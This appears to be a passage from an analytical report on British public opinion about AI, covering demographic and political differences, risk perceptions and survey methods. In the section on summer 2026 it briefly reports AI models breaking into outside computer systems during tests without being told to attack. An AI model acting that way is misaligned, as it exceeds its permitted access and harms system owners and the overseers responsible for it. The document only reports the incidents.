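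The surveys differ on whether women see more dangers from AI than men do or fewer benefits. In the ONS survey, men and women were equally likely to choose each negative impact listed, but women were less likely to expect gains such as better job prospects (7% against 11%) or a higher income (4% against 10%). In the UK AI Compass, women were more concerned than men about the individual risks, by 14 points for children's safety (65% against 51%), 11 for privacy and nine for deepfakes. The ONS question recorded only whether people thought a harm was possible, while the UK AI Compass figures seem to count only those who were "very" or "extremely" concerned. Women could therefore be as likely as men to think a harm is possible but worry about it more.

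The differences are much larger when sex is combined with age and education. Diffusion published scores that appear to be the share excited minus the share concerned. They range from −7 for men under 50 with degrees to −79 for women over 50 without degrees. Across all education levels, men under 50 scored −19 and women under 50 scored −41. Diffusion also says on its website that young women are 20 points more likely to be concerned than young men. If that figure comes from the 22-point gap between these scores, it overstates the difference in concern, because part of the gap comes from fewer women being excited.

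### Education, income and ethnicity

In the UK AI Compass, 63% of university-educated people were concerned about AI, compared with 72% of people without degrees. 25% of the university-educated were excited, compared with 15% of those who had stopped at GCSEs (exams usually taken at 16) or left education early. Stone concludes that education "does not meaningfully reduce worry", but the nine-point difference in concern is almost as large as the ten-point difference between women and men, which Stone treats as notable. Most graduates were still concerned, however.

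In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 45% of graduate workers worried that AI would replace them, compared with 34% of other workers. But concern about the economic effect of job losses was nearly the same among workers (69%) and university students (68%).

Survey evidence suggests that poorer people trust AI less. NatCen found that people of lower social class had less trust in AI systems and were more likely to believe that AI entrenches inequality. Gilbert and Zandermann cite an Alan Turing Institute analysis in which people on low incomes saw less net benefit in AI, even when other traits were the same. They also found that confidence in AI skills had recently grown mainly among people with higher incomes, which could widen the gap between income groups.

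People from ethnic minorities are more positive about AI on average. In the UK AI Compass, 30% were excited about it, against 17% of White British people, and 80% had used an AI tool, against 57%. The difference in excitement is larger than chance would normally produce, even after allowing for the survey's design effect. But Britain's ethnic minority population is younger and more concentrated in cities than the White British population, so age and place probably explain part of the difference. Gilbert and Zandermann found that ethnic minority respondents were much less likely to say they had no interest in AI, and much more likely to say that cost put them off.

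The pattern reverses for some uses, such as police facial recognition. NatCen found that 57% of Black adults and 52% of Asian adults were concerned about it, compared with 39% of the general population.

### Parents and children

In the UK AI Compass, parents of under-18s were slightly less worried than other adults about AI's threat to children, but the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in general excitement about AI (27% of parents against 16% of other adults) and in having used it (75% against 53%).

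Stone suggests that parents are calmer because they see their children using AI productively. An Alan Turing Institute survey that Gilbert and Zandermann cite offers some support: 76% of parents and carers whose children used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) felt positive about it. But age is a simpler explanation. Many parents of under-18s are between 35 and 44, the least concerned age group in the UK AI Compass, while the "non-parents" include retired people whose children have grown up. A fair test would compare parents and non-parents of the same age.

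In King's jobs survey, half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI would affect their child's career, while 15% were excited. Mothers were more likely to be worried than fathers (56% compared with 43%).

### Whether knowing more about AI reduces worry

Governments and companies often assume that people fear AI because they don't understand it, an idea that science communication researchers call the deficit model. If it were right, concern should fall as people learn about AI and use it.

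Users are indeed more positive on average. In the UK AI Compass, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. Gilbert and Zandermann's finding that 56% of non-users and 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society covers only people in work, so the number of retired non-users can't explain it. They also used a linear regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. In simplified form:

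chance of seeing AI as an opportunity = baseline + 20 × (uses AI weekly) − 6 × (woman) + 5 × (graduate) − 13 × (distrusts AI's output) + other traits

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. The paper gives the effects in "per cent", which normally means percentage points in a model of this kind. Weekly use mattered more than sex or having a degree, even among people of similar age, income and occupation.

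This doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because, as Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge, people who already like AI are more likely to take it up. In DSIT's online sample, 44% of those who didn't use generative AI said they preferred to do things without it, and 33% were worried about privacy or security. For people who avoid AI because of such worries, the worry came first. Interviewing the same people before and after they started using AI would help to separate the two effects.

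Stone doubts the deficit model and also argues that knowledge may make people more worried, which he calls the "familiarity paradox". He first cites the findings that 71% of people said they were familiar with AI and 69% were concerned. Those totals are compatible with almost any relationship between familiarity and concern. If all of the 29% who were unfamiliar with AI were concerned, the other concerned people would make up 40% of the sample, or 56% of those familiar with AI. Familiar people would then be far less worried than others, even though both totals would be the same.

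Stone's second piece of evidence comes from the six mindsets. In three of them, more than 80% of people had used AI, but the share who were concerned was 27% among the Market Optimists, 46% among the Hopeful Regulators and 81% among the Pragmatic Sceptics. Stone describes these groups as heavy users, although the figure counts anyone who had used an AI tool at all. He also sorted people into the mindsets partly by how concerned they were, so the groups were bound to differ in concern. The figures show that many people use AI and worry about it, but they can't show that using it has no effect on concern.

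The same figures suggest that AI users worry less than non-users. The three high-use mindsets make up 45% of adults, and about 52% of their members were concerned, compared with about 84% in the other three. If users and non-users within each mindset were equally concerned, about 64% of all users and 77% of all non-users would be concerned. So the average difference is moderate, and most users are still worried.

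Stone also built an "AI literacy index". According to his methods chapter, it averages nine answers in which people rated their own familiarity with AI's concepts, risks and technologies, although he presents it as a test of what they actually understand. Self-ratings measure confidence as well as knowledge. DSIT found that 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, compared with 9% of those aged 85 and over, but some of the teenagers may just have been more confident. None of this evidence includes an objective test of knowledge, so it is better evidence of use and confidence than of understanding.

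The trend over time is harder to explain with the deficit model. NatCen found in late 2024 that 40% of adults had used a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. About a year later, DSIT found that 59% had used some form of generative AI in the previous three months. The definitions differ, but use has clearly spread, and concern grew over roughly the same period. In the ONS series, the share who didn't know whether AI had more risks or benefits fell from 12% to 5%, while the share who saw more risks rose. Any reassurance from using AI must have been too weak to outweigh other sources of worry, such as news about job losses and fraud.

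People who use AI often can also worry about it. In King's jobs survey, 77% of university students used AI at least a few times a month, against 46% of workers, and 43% thought it was positive for humanity, against 24% of the public. But 34% of students expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. Deltapoll found that Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards) used AI more regularly than Millennials or Baby Boomers, but were also more likely to limit their use of it, and they saw more risks than benefits.

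### Whether people worry about what they stand to lose

What people expect to gain or lose from AI explains some of the differences between groups well. People over 70 rarely fear for their jobs and are the group most open to AI in medicine, where they may have most to gain. The ONS found that 26% of them thought AI could improve their access to healthcare, compared with 15% of those aged 16 to 29. Women expect fewer gains than men and are more negative overall.

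Graduates are more worried than others about losing their own jobs, but less worried about AI in general. This may be because they expect the benefits to outweigh the threat, or because more of them use AI. DSIT found that 75% of graduates had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications.

Much of the concern about AI is about what it will do to other people or to the country, so personal loss can't explain the overall level of concern. In King's jobs survey, 69% of workers worried about the economic effect of job losses, but only 38% worried about their own job. The same survey found that 60% of the public thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while 27% said it had harmed their own.

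### Whether worried people are simply cautious

Some people might worry about AI because they worry about most risks. Researchers could test this by asking the same respondents about unrelated dangers, such as flying or food additives, and checking whether the differences between groups shrink among equally cautious people. The regression by Gilbert and Zandermann controlled for age, income, occupation and AI use but not general caution. The remaining six-point difference between women and men could partly reflect caution, or something else the model omitted, such as different experiences of online abuse.

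General caution could raise people's concern about every use of AI, but it can't explain why the same group may be wary of one use and relaxed about another. Older people trust AI more than younger people do in medicine, but less in customer service. Black and Asian adults are especially worried about police facial recognition, even though ethnic minorities are more enthusiastic about AI.

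## Catastrophic risk and biological misuse in the polls

Three in four UK adults say they are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, and roughly three in ten are strongly worried. But only about one in eleven names AI when asked an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction.

### Direct questions about a threat to humanity

In a YouGov online survey of UK adults in early December 2025, 29% were very concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 45% were somewhat concerned, and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. Most of the 75% who were concerned chose the milder answer. The question sets no date and doesn't define a threat, so someone who expects mass unemployment in the 2040s could say they were concerned. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how many people worry about extinction or mass death.

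The UK AI Compass surveyed the same company's panel in the same weeks and asked about specific catastrophes. It found that 32% were extremely concerned that AI would take control of nuclear weapons and 30% that it would create biological weapons. These figures are close to YouGov's 29%, although the UK AI Compass offered five levels of concern and YouGov four. At the end of 2025, about three in ten adults were strongly worried about each of these dangers, though not necessarily the same people.

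Neither survey asked directly about losing control of AI. The nearest item among the UK AI Compass's fourteen risks is the one on nuclear weapons. People trust AI less when it acts for itself. In YouGov's December polling, 42% distrusted it to provide information, 60% distrusted it to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would never let it act on their behalf unless they approved each action. But someone can want to approve what AI does for them without believing that it will escape human control.

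Two YouGov polls from autumn 2026 can't be compared with the 75% to see whether concern has changed, because neither asked how worried people were about AI. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. One person might call a 2% chance realistic because the stakes are so high, while another might call a 10% chance unrealistic because it probably won't happen. On 14 October 2026, YouGov asked people to choose the biggest threat to the UK from a list. Anyone who was very afraid of AI but slightly more afraid of Russia would not be counted in AI's total.

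### What people fear and what they expect

Stone asked UK AI Compass respondents how concerned they were about each of the fourteen risks, and charted how many people expected each outcome. The table leaves out "Improve our quality of life", which is a benefit.

| Possible effect of AI | Extremely concerned | Extremely or very concerned | Expect it | Concern (second column) minus expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
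| Fake photographs and videos | 51% | 77% | 85% | −8 |
| Less personal privacy | 36% | 64% | 61% | +3 |
| Threats to children's safety | 34% | 58% | 40% | +18 |
| Control of nuclear weapons | 32% | 53% | 23% | +30 |
| Creation of biological weapons | 30% | 52% | 38% | +14 |
| Replacement of low-paying jobs | 29% | 55% | 54% | +1 |
| Lower wages | 28% | 57% | 44% | +13 |
| Weaker national security | 27% | 51% | 37% | +14 |
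| Less UK control of its laws and digital systems | 23% | 48% | 40% | +8 |
| Manipulation of financial markets | 22% | 50% | 48% | +2 |
| Higher energy or water bills | 22% | 47% | 34% | +13 |
| Reinforcement of existing biases | 17% | 41% | 41% | 0 |
| Replacement of high-paying jobs | 11% | 26% | 29% | −3 |

The "expect it" column very probably shows what people expect, although Stone's caption for those figures gives the wording of a different question, about whether AI's impact on various areas of life will be positive or negative. The items are outcomes, such as replacing low-paying jobs, so "negative" would be an odd answer to them. In a separate chart of concern against perceived likelihood, Stone also identifies privacy, low-paying jobs and financial markets as the risks that people both fear and expect. These have the three highest figures in the column, apart from fake pictures,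 which that chart omits.

Nuclear and biological weapons rank fourth and fifth by the share of people who are "extremely" concerned, but fall to sixth and seventh, behind wages and low-paying jobs, when the "very" concerned are added. The exact rank means little, since only five percentage points separate the fourth item from the eighth among the "extremely" concerned figures. People are also more divided about the nuclear risk than about most others, with 13% not concerned about it at all, compared with 5% for privacy.

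Stone groups biological weapons, nuclear weapons and children's safety as risks that frighten people but seem distant. The description fits nuclear weapons well. Only 23% expected AI to take control of them, the lowest figure in the table, while 53% were very or extremely concerned. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of the sample were seriously worried about something they didn't expect to happen.

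The description fits biological weapons less well. The gap between concern and expectation is 14 points, the same as for national security and about the same as for wages and energy bills. Nearly four in ten people expected AI to create biological weapons, only slightly fewer than expected it to threaten children's safety. Much of the public seems to see this as a real prospect.

There is nothing irrational about fearing an unlikely event. Risk analysts often multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do:

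expected harm = probability × size of the harm

A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, compared with 100 for an accident that is certain to kill 100 people. Someone who weighs risks this way could be far more worried about the attack while being almost sure that it won't happen. Other respondents may ignore probability and answer as if the question were "How bad would this be?" The survey can't distinguish these two kinds of answer, and the second is weak evidence of how much danger people think they are in.

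### Biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts remain unsure how much these models raise the actual risk, because an attacker would still face practical obstacles such as getting materials and equipment.

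British polling on the subject is scarce, and the UK AI Compass is the main source. Respondents rated their concern that AI would "create bio-weapons", a wording that doesn't quite match what the experts describe because it doesn't mention a person using the AI. Some may have pictured a terrorist with a chatbot, others a military laboratory or an AI that designs a virus for its own purposes. The 52% who were very or extremely concerned therefore includes people worried about misuse and others worried about loss of control, who might want different policies. Checking who buys synthetic DNA, for example, could help stop a terrorist but would do little to reassure someone who fears the AI itself.

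Expectations differed widely between Stone's six mindsets. In three of them, between 13% and 17% of people expected AI to create biological weapons, compared with 46%, 49% and 72% in the others. For nuclear weapons, the range was 3% to 50%. Some of this spread comes from how Stone formed the groups.

More surprisingly, 61% of people in marginal seats were very or extremely concerned about biological weapons, compared with 50% in safer seats. The gaps for the other two AI risks in Stone's comparison were much smaller, at four points for the manipulation of financial markets and three for lower wages. So people in marginal seats aren't simply more worried about AI in general.

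One possible explanation is that marginal seats contain more of the kinds of people who worry about biological weapons. Reform UK had 34% support in marginal seats and 25% elsewhere, and 45% of people in marginal seats watched television news every day, compared with 35% elsewhere. The effect of such a difference is easy to work out:

points explained = (group's share in marginal seats − its share elsewhere) × (its level of concern − everyone else's)

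If Reform voters were 20 points more concerned than other people, their extra numbers would explain about two of the eleven points (0.09 × 20). Even if every Reform voter were worried and nobody else was, the party mix would explain only nine points. The same calculation for daily television viewers gives two points in the realistic case and ten in the extreme one. Neither party support nor television news alone can explain the gap, and the gap is not evidence that Reform voters are especially afraid of biological weapons.

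The eleven-point gap between marginal and safe seats could plausibly be due to chance, even though it would normally count as significant. With 400 people in the marginal-seat boost and a design effect of 2.1, the margin of error on the gap is about eight points, and a gap of eleven would appear by chance about once in every 200 comparisons. But the survey has so many variables that an analyst who compares marginal and safe seats on hundreds of them should expect one or two such results. A second survey with the same question could cheaply settle whether the gap is real.

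### What people mention without a list

Far fewer people think of catastrophe unprompted. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, found that when AI comes up, 18% of people think first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% think first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society.

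Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters (10%). The question was specifically about extinction, so the low figure for AI can't be explained by people thinking about jobs or deepfakes instead.

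Some of the 91% who didn't name AI may still consider it a danger. Someone who ranks AI fourth, behind nuclear war, climate change and disease, would leave it out. Others might name a cause that AI could contribute to, such as "pandemic" if they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, or "war" if they fear automated weapons. Rethink Priorities also found that the order of the risks was similar to that in a 2023 YouGov poll that used a different method, so the open format alone is less likely to have pushed AI down the list.

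When people bring up AI misuse unprompted, they tend to mean crime and deception. In YouGov interviews conducted by an AI interviewer, 32% of UK participants raised misuse and online harms, a category covering fraud, scams, deepfakes and abusive content. Everyday worries can also lead people to bleak conclusions. A man from the North West, aged 55 or over, complained about the manipulation of news and social media and predicted that it would "all end in chaos". A pollster could reasonably classify his answer as concern about misinformation or about the collapse of society.

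### Science fiction and the off switch

Three in four people say that AI could threaten humanity, and films about killer robots are an obvious possible explanation. Stone asked respondents to explain AI to a friend in their own words and sorted the replies by the imagery they used. About 11% described AI as something supernatural, science-fictional or beyond human control. One person wrote, "You're playing with fire. Terminator." But the category is broad enough to include the remark that AI "is not sentient. Yet."

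If films were the main source of the concern, more people might be expected to use this sort of language. Even among the Alarmed Populists, the mindset in which 97% are concerned about AI, only 18% did so, although Stone concludes that this group's fears are about "existential loss of control". However, the question was about what AI is and might mean, not about its dangers. A direct question about a threat to humanity could bring *The Terminator* to mind in people who would not mention it when describing AI to a friend.

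Some people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe outright. In one of Stone's focus groups, in April 2026, a woman he calls Kirstie called it "scaremongering" and compared it with the fuss over the millennium bug. Freya said you could "pull the plug out and it's gone", and Dionne thought it silly to imagine people becoming prisoners of AI. Stone believes that those who talk of extinction misjudge what people are worried about now. In his survey, a message about runaway AI did worse than most of the others he tested.

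Three people in one room are weak evidence about the country, especially when 53% of Stone's own survey sample were very or extremely concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Stone also quotes a retired man who compared AI to "a God that could destroy our whole society". But Freya's comment is useful because she explains why she thinks the danger is small: people can always switch the machine off. Evidence that AI systems are hard to contain might change her mind, whereas someone who finds the whole subject silly would be harder to persuade.

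### The break-ins of summer 2026

Evidence of that kind arrived in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The best-documented rise in worry about AI came before these incidents. ONS (2026) finished the fieldwork for its latest figures on 28 June, so incidents later in the summer can't have caused the rise.

YouGov and Ipsos reported growing worry in September, in the aftermath of the break-ins, but the timing doesn't prove that the break-ins caused it. Many people may have been reacting to the public warnings that preceded YouGov's findings. The ONS series had also been rising before the summer, so some further increase was likely anyway. The clearest test would be to repeat the December 2025 question about a threat to humanity and compare the answers with the original 75%.

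On 25 September 2026, YouGov asked a question closer to the subject of the break-ins, about how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data. This combines two problems, so someone who trusted companies to stop their models from misbehaving, but not to stop criminals from using them, could not answer accurately. The summer's incidents involved models misbehaving without a criminal telling them to attack, so low confidence may not be a response to those incidents.

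Earlier warnings also coincided with a sudden rise in concern. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points after six years of tracking. ChatGPT had recently become famous, and senior figures in the field had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov also found in 2023 that humanity's survival was the first thought about AI for 18% of people, a share that had hardly changed since the company last asked. More people seem to have accepted that the danger was serious without thinking about it more often.

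American figures suggest that alarming news doesn't affect everyone equally. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same AI advances and warnings, so something else, such as the positions their politicians took or the news they followed, probably influenced their reactions. British parties don't closely match American ones, so a similar split in Britain could look quite different.

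## Party support and political values

In Britain, people's political values make a clear difference to their views of AI in policing and welfare, but much less difference to their views of most other uses. Large majorities on the left and the right say laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Supporters of different parties disagree more about taxing AI and about the power of billionaires.

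Party support can change within months, but values, such as how far someone wants the state to redistribute income, usually change slowly. In the UK AI Compass survey of late 2025, reported in Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, Reform had more than twice as many supporters as the Conservatives. YouGov's *Voting intention, 20-21 September 2026* (2026) put the two parties level on 21%, so "Reform voters" in a recent poll are partly different people from those in the 2025 survey. Supporters of the same party can also hold very different values. One explanation NatCen examines for Reform's rise is a protest vote, which could unite people who agree on little except that the country is in a bad state.

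### The two scales

The best British evidence on values comes from the British Social Attitudes study by Sippy and colleagues, which uses the NatCen panel survey of late 2024. NatCen asks panel members how far they agree with political statements and averages their answers into scores on two scales. The left–right scale covers economic views, such as whether the government should redistribute income and whether big business benefits its owners at the expense of workers. The libertarian–authoritarian scale covers views on social order, such as whether schools should teach children to obey authority and whether criminals should get stiffer sentences.

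Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. These labels are relative to the sample, so a person in the right-wing third only has to be further right than the other two-thirds of respondents.

"Libertarian" here means liberal on social questions, not opposed to government intervention in the economy. Sippy and colleagues sometimes use the second meaning, as when they suggest that libertarians like driverless cars because the cars increase competition and choice. The scale has no questions about markets, so it can't support that explanation. The libertarians in the study were also keener on AI laws than the authoritarians, which would be strange if they disliked regulation.

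### Which uses divide people

The survey asked how beneficial people thought each of eight uses of AI would be, and how concerned they were about it. Both questions had four possible answers, from "very" to "not at all". Sippy and colleagues then calculated a score for each person:

net benefit = benefit score − concern score

Scores run from −3 to +3. Someone who considers a use very beneficial and isn't at all concerned about it scores +3. Someone who considers it very beneficial but is also very concerned scores 0, as does someone who sees no benefit and has no concern.

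| Use of AI | Left | Right | Gap | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
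| Detecting cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

On welfare, the average left-winger is more concerned than hopeful and the average right-winger is slightly more hopeful than concerned. On facial recognition, left-wingers, right-wingers, libertarians and authoritarians are all positive on average, but authoritarians are much more so than libertarians. Even this gap of 0.9 points is only 15% of the response scale's six-point range.

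Sippy and colleagues suggest that public-sector uses may be more divisive than consumer products, but the figures only partly support this. Cancer scans are a public service in Britain and hardly divide people, while loan decisions, which private lenders make, produce the third-largest gap between left and right. Driverless cars produce the third-largest gap between libertarians and authoritarians. The three uses at the top of the table are better described as ones where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom, their income or their chance of a loan. People who worry about unfair treatment have more reason to object to these uses than to cancer scans.

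Left-wing and right-wing people differ mainly in how concerned they are. Almost the same share of each group considered mental health chatbots beneficial (36% of left-wing and 35% of right-wing people), but 68% of left-wing people were concerned about them, compared with 59% of right-wing people.

### The reasons people give

For each use, people also picked benefits and worries from a list. On police facial recognition, 63% of left-wing people worried that a mistake could lead to false accusations, compared with 45% of right-wing people. On welfare, 23% of left-wing people and 8% of right-wing people worried about discrimination. Left-wing people were also more likely to worry about job losses for all seven uses where the list included them, with the widest gap for robotic care assistants (62% against 44%).

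These differences can cancel out in the overall score. The left-wing and right-wing groups had the same score for driverless cars, but the left-wing group was more likely both to worry about jobs (60% against 47%) and to expect faster and more efficient travel (35% against 30%).

Libertarians worried more than authoritarians about discrimination in policing (25% against 9%) and in cancer detection (29% against 15%). For driverless cars and care robots, 26% of both groups ticked discrimination as a concern. Authoritarians worried more than libertarians that AI would make mistakes with cancer scans (27% against 20%), but less about false accusations by the police.

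In the study, libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to tick speed and efficiency as a benefit for every one of the eight uses of AI except facial recognition. The gap was 62% to 50% for large language models and 40% to 25% for driverless cars. Right-wing people ticked speed more often than left-wing people for only three of the eight uses, and never by more than six points. These results don't support the study's opening summary on speed, which states that authoritarian and right-wing people are more likely to see benefits in speed and accuracy.

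### What remains after allowing for age, income and education

Older people tend to be more authoritarian, and richer people tend to be further right, so some of these gaps could really be about age or money. To check, Sippy and colleagues ran a regression for each use:

net benefit = baseline + a × (left–right score) + b × (libertarian–authoritarian score) + ethnicity + digital skills + income + age + education

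Among people who were alike in other respects, each extra point towards the right went with a net benefit score for facial recognition that was 0.18 higher, and each extra point towards authoritarianism with one that was 0.52 higher. Two such people who were two points apart on the libertarian–authoritarian scale would therefore differ by about one point in net benefit. For mental health chatbots, each point towards authoritarianism added 0.10, so the same two people would differ by only 0.2. Right-wing views went with a significantly higher score for every use except driverless cars.

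Each regression included between 2,300 and 2,850 people, so even small effects count as statistically significant. The share of variation between people that the whole model explains is a better guide to their importance. This was 16% for facial recognition, 9% for welfare and 5% or less for everything else, down to 1% for mental health chatbots. These percentages include the contribution of age, income and the other traits, so how left-wing or authoritarian someone is explains even less.

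Other traits sometimes mattered more than position on the left–right scale. Having basic digital skills raised the score for robotic care assistants by 0.45, while each point on the scale raised it by 0.09. Being Black raised the score for large language models by 0.69 and lowered the score for facial recognition by 0.36.

The regressions don't control for sex. If women, who tend to be more negative about AI, were also further left in this sample, part of the apparent effect of left-wing views would be a difference between women and men. The omission is unlikely to explain the large gaps on welfare and policing, but it could matter for gaps as small as 0.1.

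### Support for regulation on left and right

Support for regulation is slightly higher on the left than on the right, though Sippy and colleagues describe it as equally high. When they asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left-wing third and 70% of the right-wing third chose laws and regulations. The difference was larger between libertarians (77%) and authoritarians (67%). Approval by a government regulator was less popular, chosen by between 54% and 58% of each of the four groups.

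The six-point gap between left and right is small but statistically significant, even with the same controls. By the study's estimates, moving one point to the right would lower the share who select laws from 72% to about 70%, while moving one point towards authoritarianism would lower it to about 68%. Income has a larger effect. A household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, would raise a share of 65% to about 76%.

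The wording of the question may also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Respondents chose what would make them more comfortable, so those who were already comfortable had little reason to tick anything. Right-wing people are less concerned about most uses of AI, and some of them may have left the box for laws empty because they were already comfortable rather than because they oppose laws.

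### Differences between party supporters

The clearest party differences are over tax. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 47% of the public supported a tax on work that AI does in place of people, and 20% opposed it. Among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024, support was between 55% and 58%. Conservative voters were in favour by 38% to 27%, and Reform voters were almost evenly split, with 34% in favour and 31% against.

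Whether these gaps are real depends on how many people each party group contains. In January, YouGov (2026) polled 2,121 people, including 575 who had voted Labour in 2024, 328 Conservative voters, 256 Reform voters and 128 Green voters. In a poll of that size, the gap between Labour and Conservative voters on the AI tax would have a margin of error of about seven points, well below the gap of at least 17 points that YouGov found. The four-point gap between Conservative and Reform voters would have a margin of error of about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance.

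Support for the tax also depends on what people think of taxes in general, so a Conservative who is very worried about AI may still oppose a new tax on business, and a Green who isn't worried may welcome one. The results fit the usual left-right division on economic policy and are weak evidence of who is more afraid of AI.

Labour supporters were the heaviest users of AI assistants in a Freshwater Strategy poll from June 2026, reported in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Across all voters, 66% had used tools such as ChatGPT, and frequent users were more optimistic than non-users. The party difference may have little to do with politics, because Labour's support was near its lowest point and its remaining supporters were an unusual group. In the UK AI Compass, for example, Labour did better among ethnic minority voters than among White voters, and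 ethnic minority voters were also more likely to have used AI.

Diffusion reports that people who stayed with Labour were less anxious about AI than those who left, but it doesn't give the level of concern for each party. Its six mindsets allow a rough estimate, because the report gives the share of each mindset that is concerned and, for several, the share that supports Reform or the Greens. If each party's supporters were as worried as other people in their mindset, about three-quarters of Reform supporters and almost four-fifths of Green supporters would be concerned, compared with 69% of people overall. Supporters of the two parties therefore seem to be about equally worried, although the parties disagree on most issues.

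That result seems to conflict with the British Social Attitudes findings, in which right-wing and authoritarian people were more positive about most uses of AI. Age and education may explain the difference. Many Reform supporters in the UK AI Compass belonged to the Disengaged Traditionalists. Two-thirds of that group were over 55, and fewer than a third had used AI. Such people could be uneasy about AI in general and still like the idea of the police using it to catch criminals.

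### Reining in billionaires

The UK AI Compass asked people to choose between two aims: to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth". Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second.

| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
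| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |

The correct figure for Labour is almost certainly 62%, which appears in both the online report and its PDF version, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*. Only the summary page, Diffusion's *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us*, gives 73%. The report's Labour row adds up to 100% with 62% in the first column, so it wouldn't with 73%. The summary page probably didn't count 2024 voters instead of current supporters, because its figures for the other parties are identical to the report's.

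The summary page also describes the question as being about "the US tech billionaires behind AI", but the options quoted in the report don't mention AI, technology companies or the United States. After a long series of questions about AI, some respondents may well have thought of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, but others may have thought of newspaper owners or hedge funds. The question is closer to the statements about big business on the left–right scale than to a question about AI policy.

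The survey question's two options aren't opposites. A voter can want to limit the power of billionaires and also support engineers, and "unchecked power" is hard to defend. For Reform supporters, the margin of error is about six points after allowing for the survey's design effect, so the true figure could be just under half, but the lead over the pro-business option is much too large to be due to chance.

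Diffusion concludes that this is the only policy argument it tested that unites Green and Reform supporters, and recommends presenting AI regulation as a way to rein in billionaire tech power. But the same report calls the demand for stronger AI laws near-universal, at 85%. Reform supporters made up about a quarter of the sample, so their support for AI laws could be as low as 55% only if about 95% of everyone else wanted them. AI laws are probably more popular with Reform supporters than reining in billionaires is.

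The AI tax is a useful comparison because it is a specific measure that would cost technology companies money. Reform voters were almost evenly divided on it, although a majority of Reform supporters in the UK AI Compass were against billionaires. The two groups differ slightly, since YouGov counted people who voted Reform in 2024, while Diffusion counted the party's much larger following in late 2025, which included former Labour voters. Even so, a general dislike of billionaires doesn't seem to lead automatically to support for a particular policy.

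### What the parties say

Voters sometimes adopt the position of a party they already support, which political scientists call cue-taking. This could explain the differences over AI only if the parties have clear positions that their supporters know about.

Labour's message on AI has changed more than once, so supporters looking to the party for guidance could have found conflicting views. Despite the manifesto's promise of binding rules, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described the government's approach as "light touch, but assertive", and the government relied on voluntary agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, Starmer's former chief of staff Morgan McSweeney argued that democracies would fall behind if they failed to embrace AI, and Tony Blair urged ministers to put it at the centre of economic policy. Burnham has since warned that AI could develop faster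 than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

The Greens have been more consistent. Their 2024 manifesto called for a precautionary approach to the harms and risks of AI. In 2026 their leader, Zack Polanski, questioned Blair's links to technology donors and warned of suspicion that large companies were "buying access to the government", as City AM reported. The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto proposed a single regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, with rules on transparency and bias.

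The Conservatives set up what is now the AI Security Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but chose not to pass a general AI law. Reform promised in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which makes websites and apps responsible for protecting children and removing illegal content. That suggests Reform prefers lighter regulation of technology companies, though the Act isn't mainly about AI.

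Diffusion described AI policy as "politically unclaimed" in June 2026. If that was right, party cues can't have had much influence on earlier surveys. Support for AI laws also rose from 62% in late 2022 to 72% in late 2024, even though a Conservative and then a Labour government declined to pass any.

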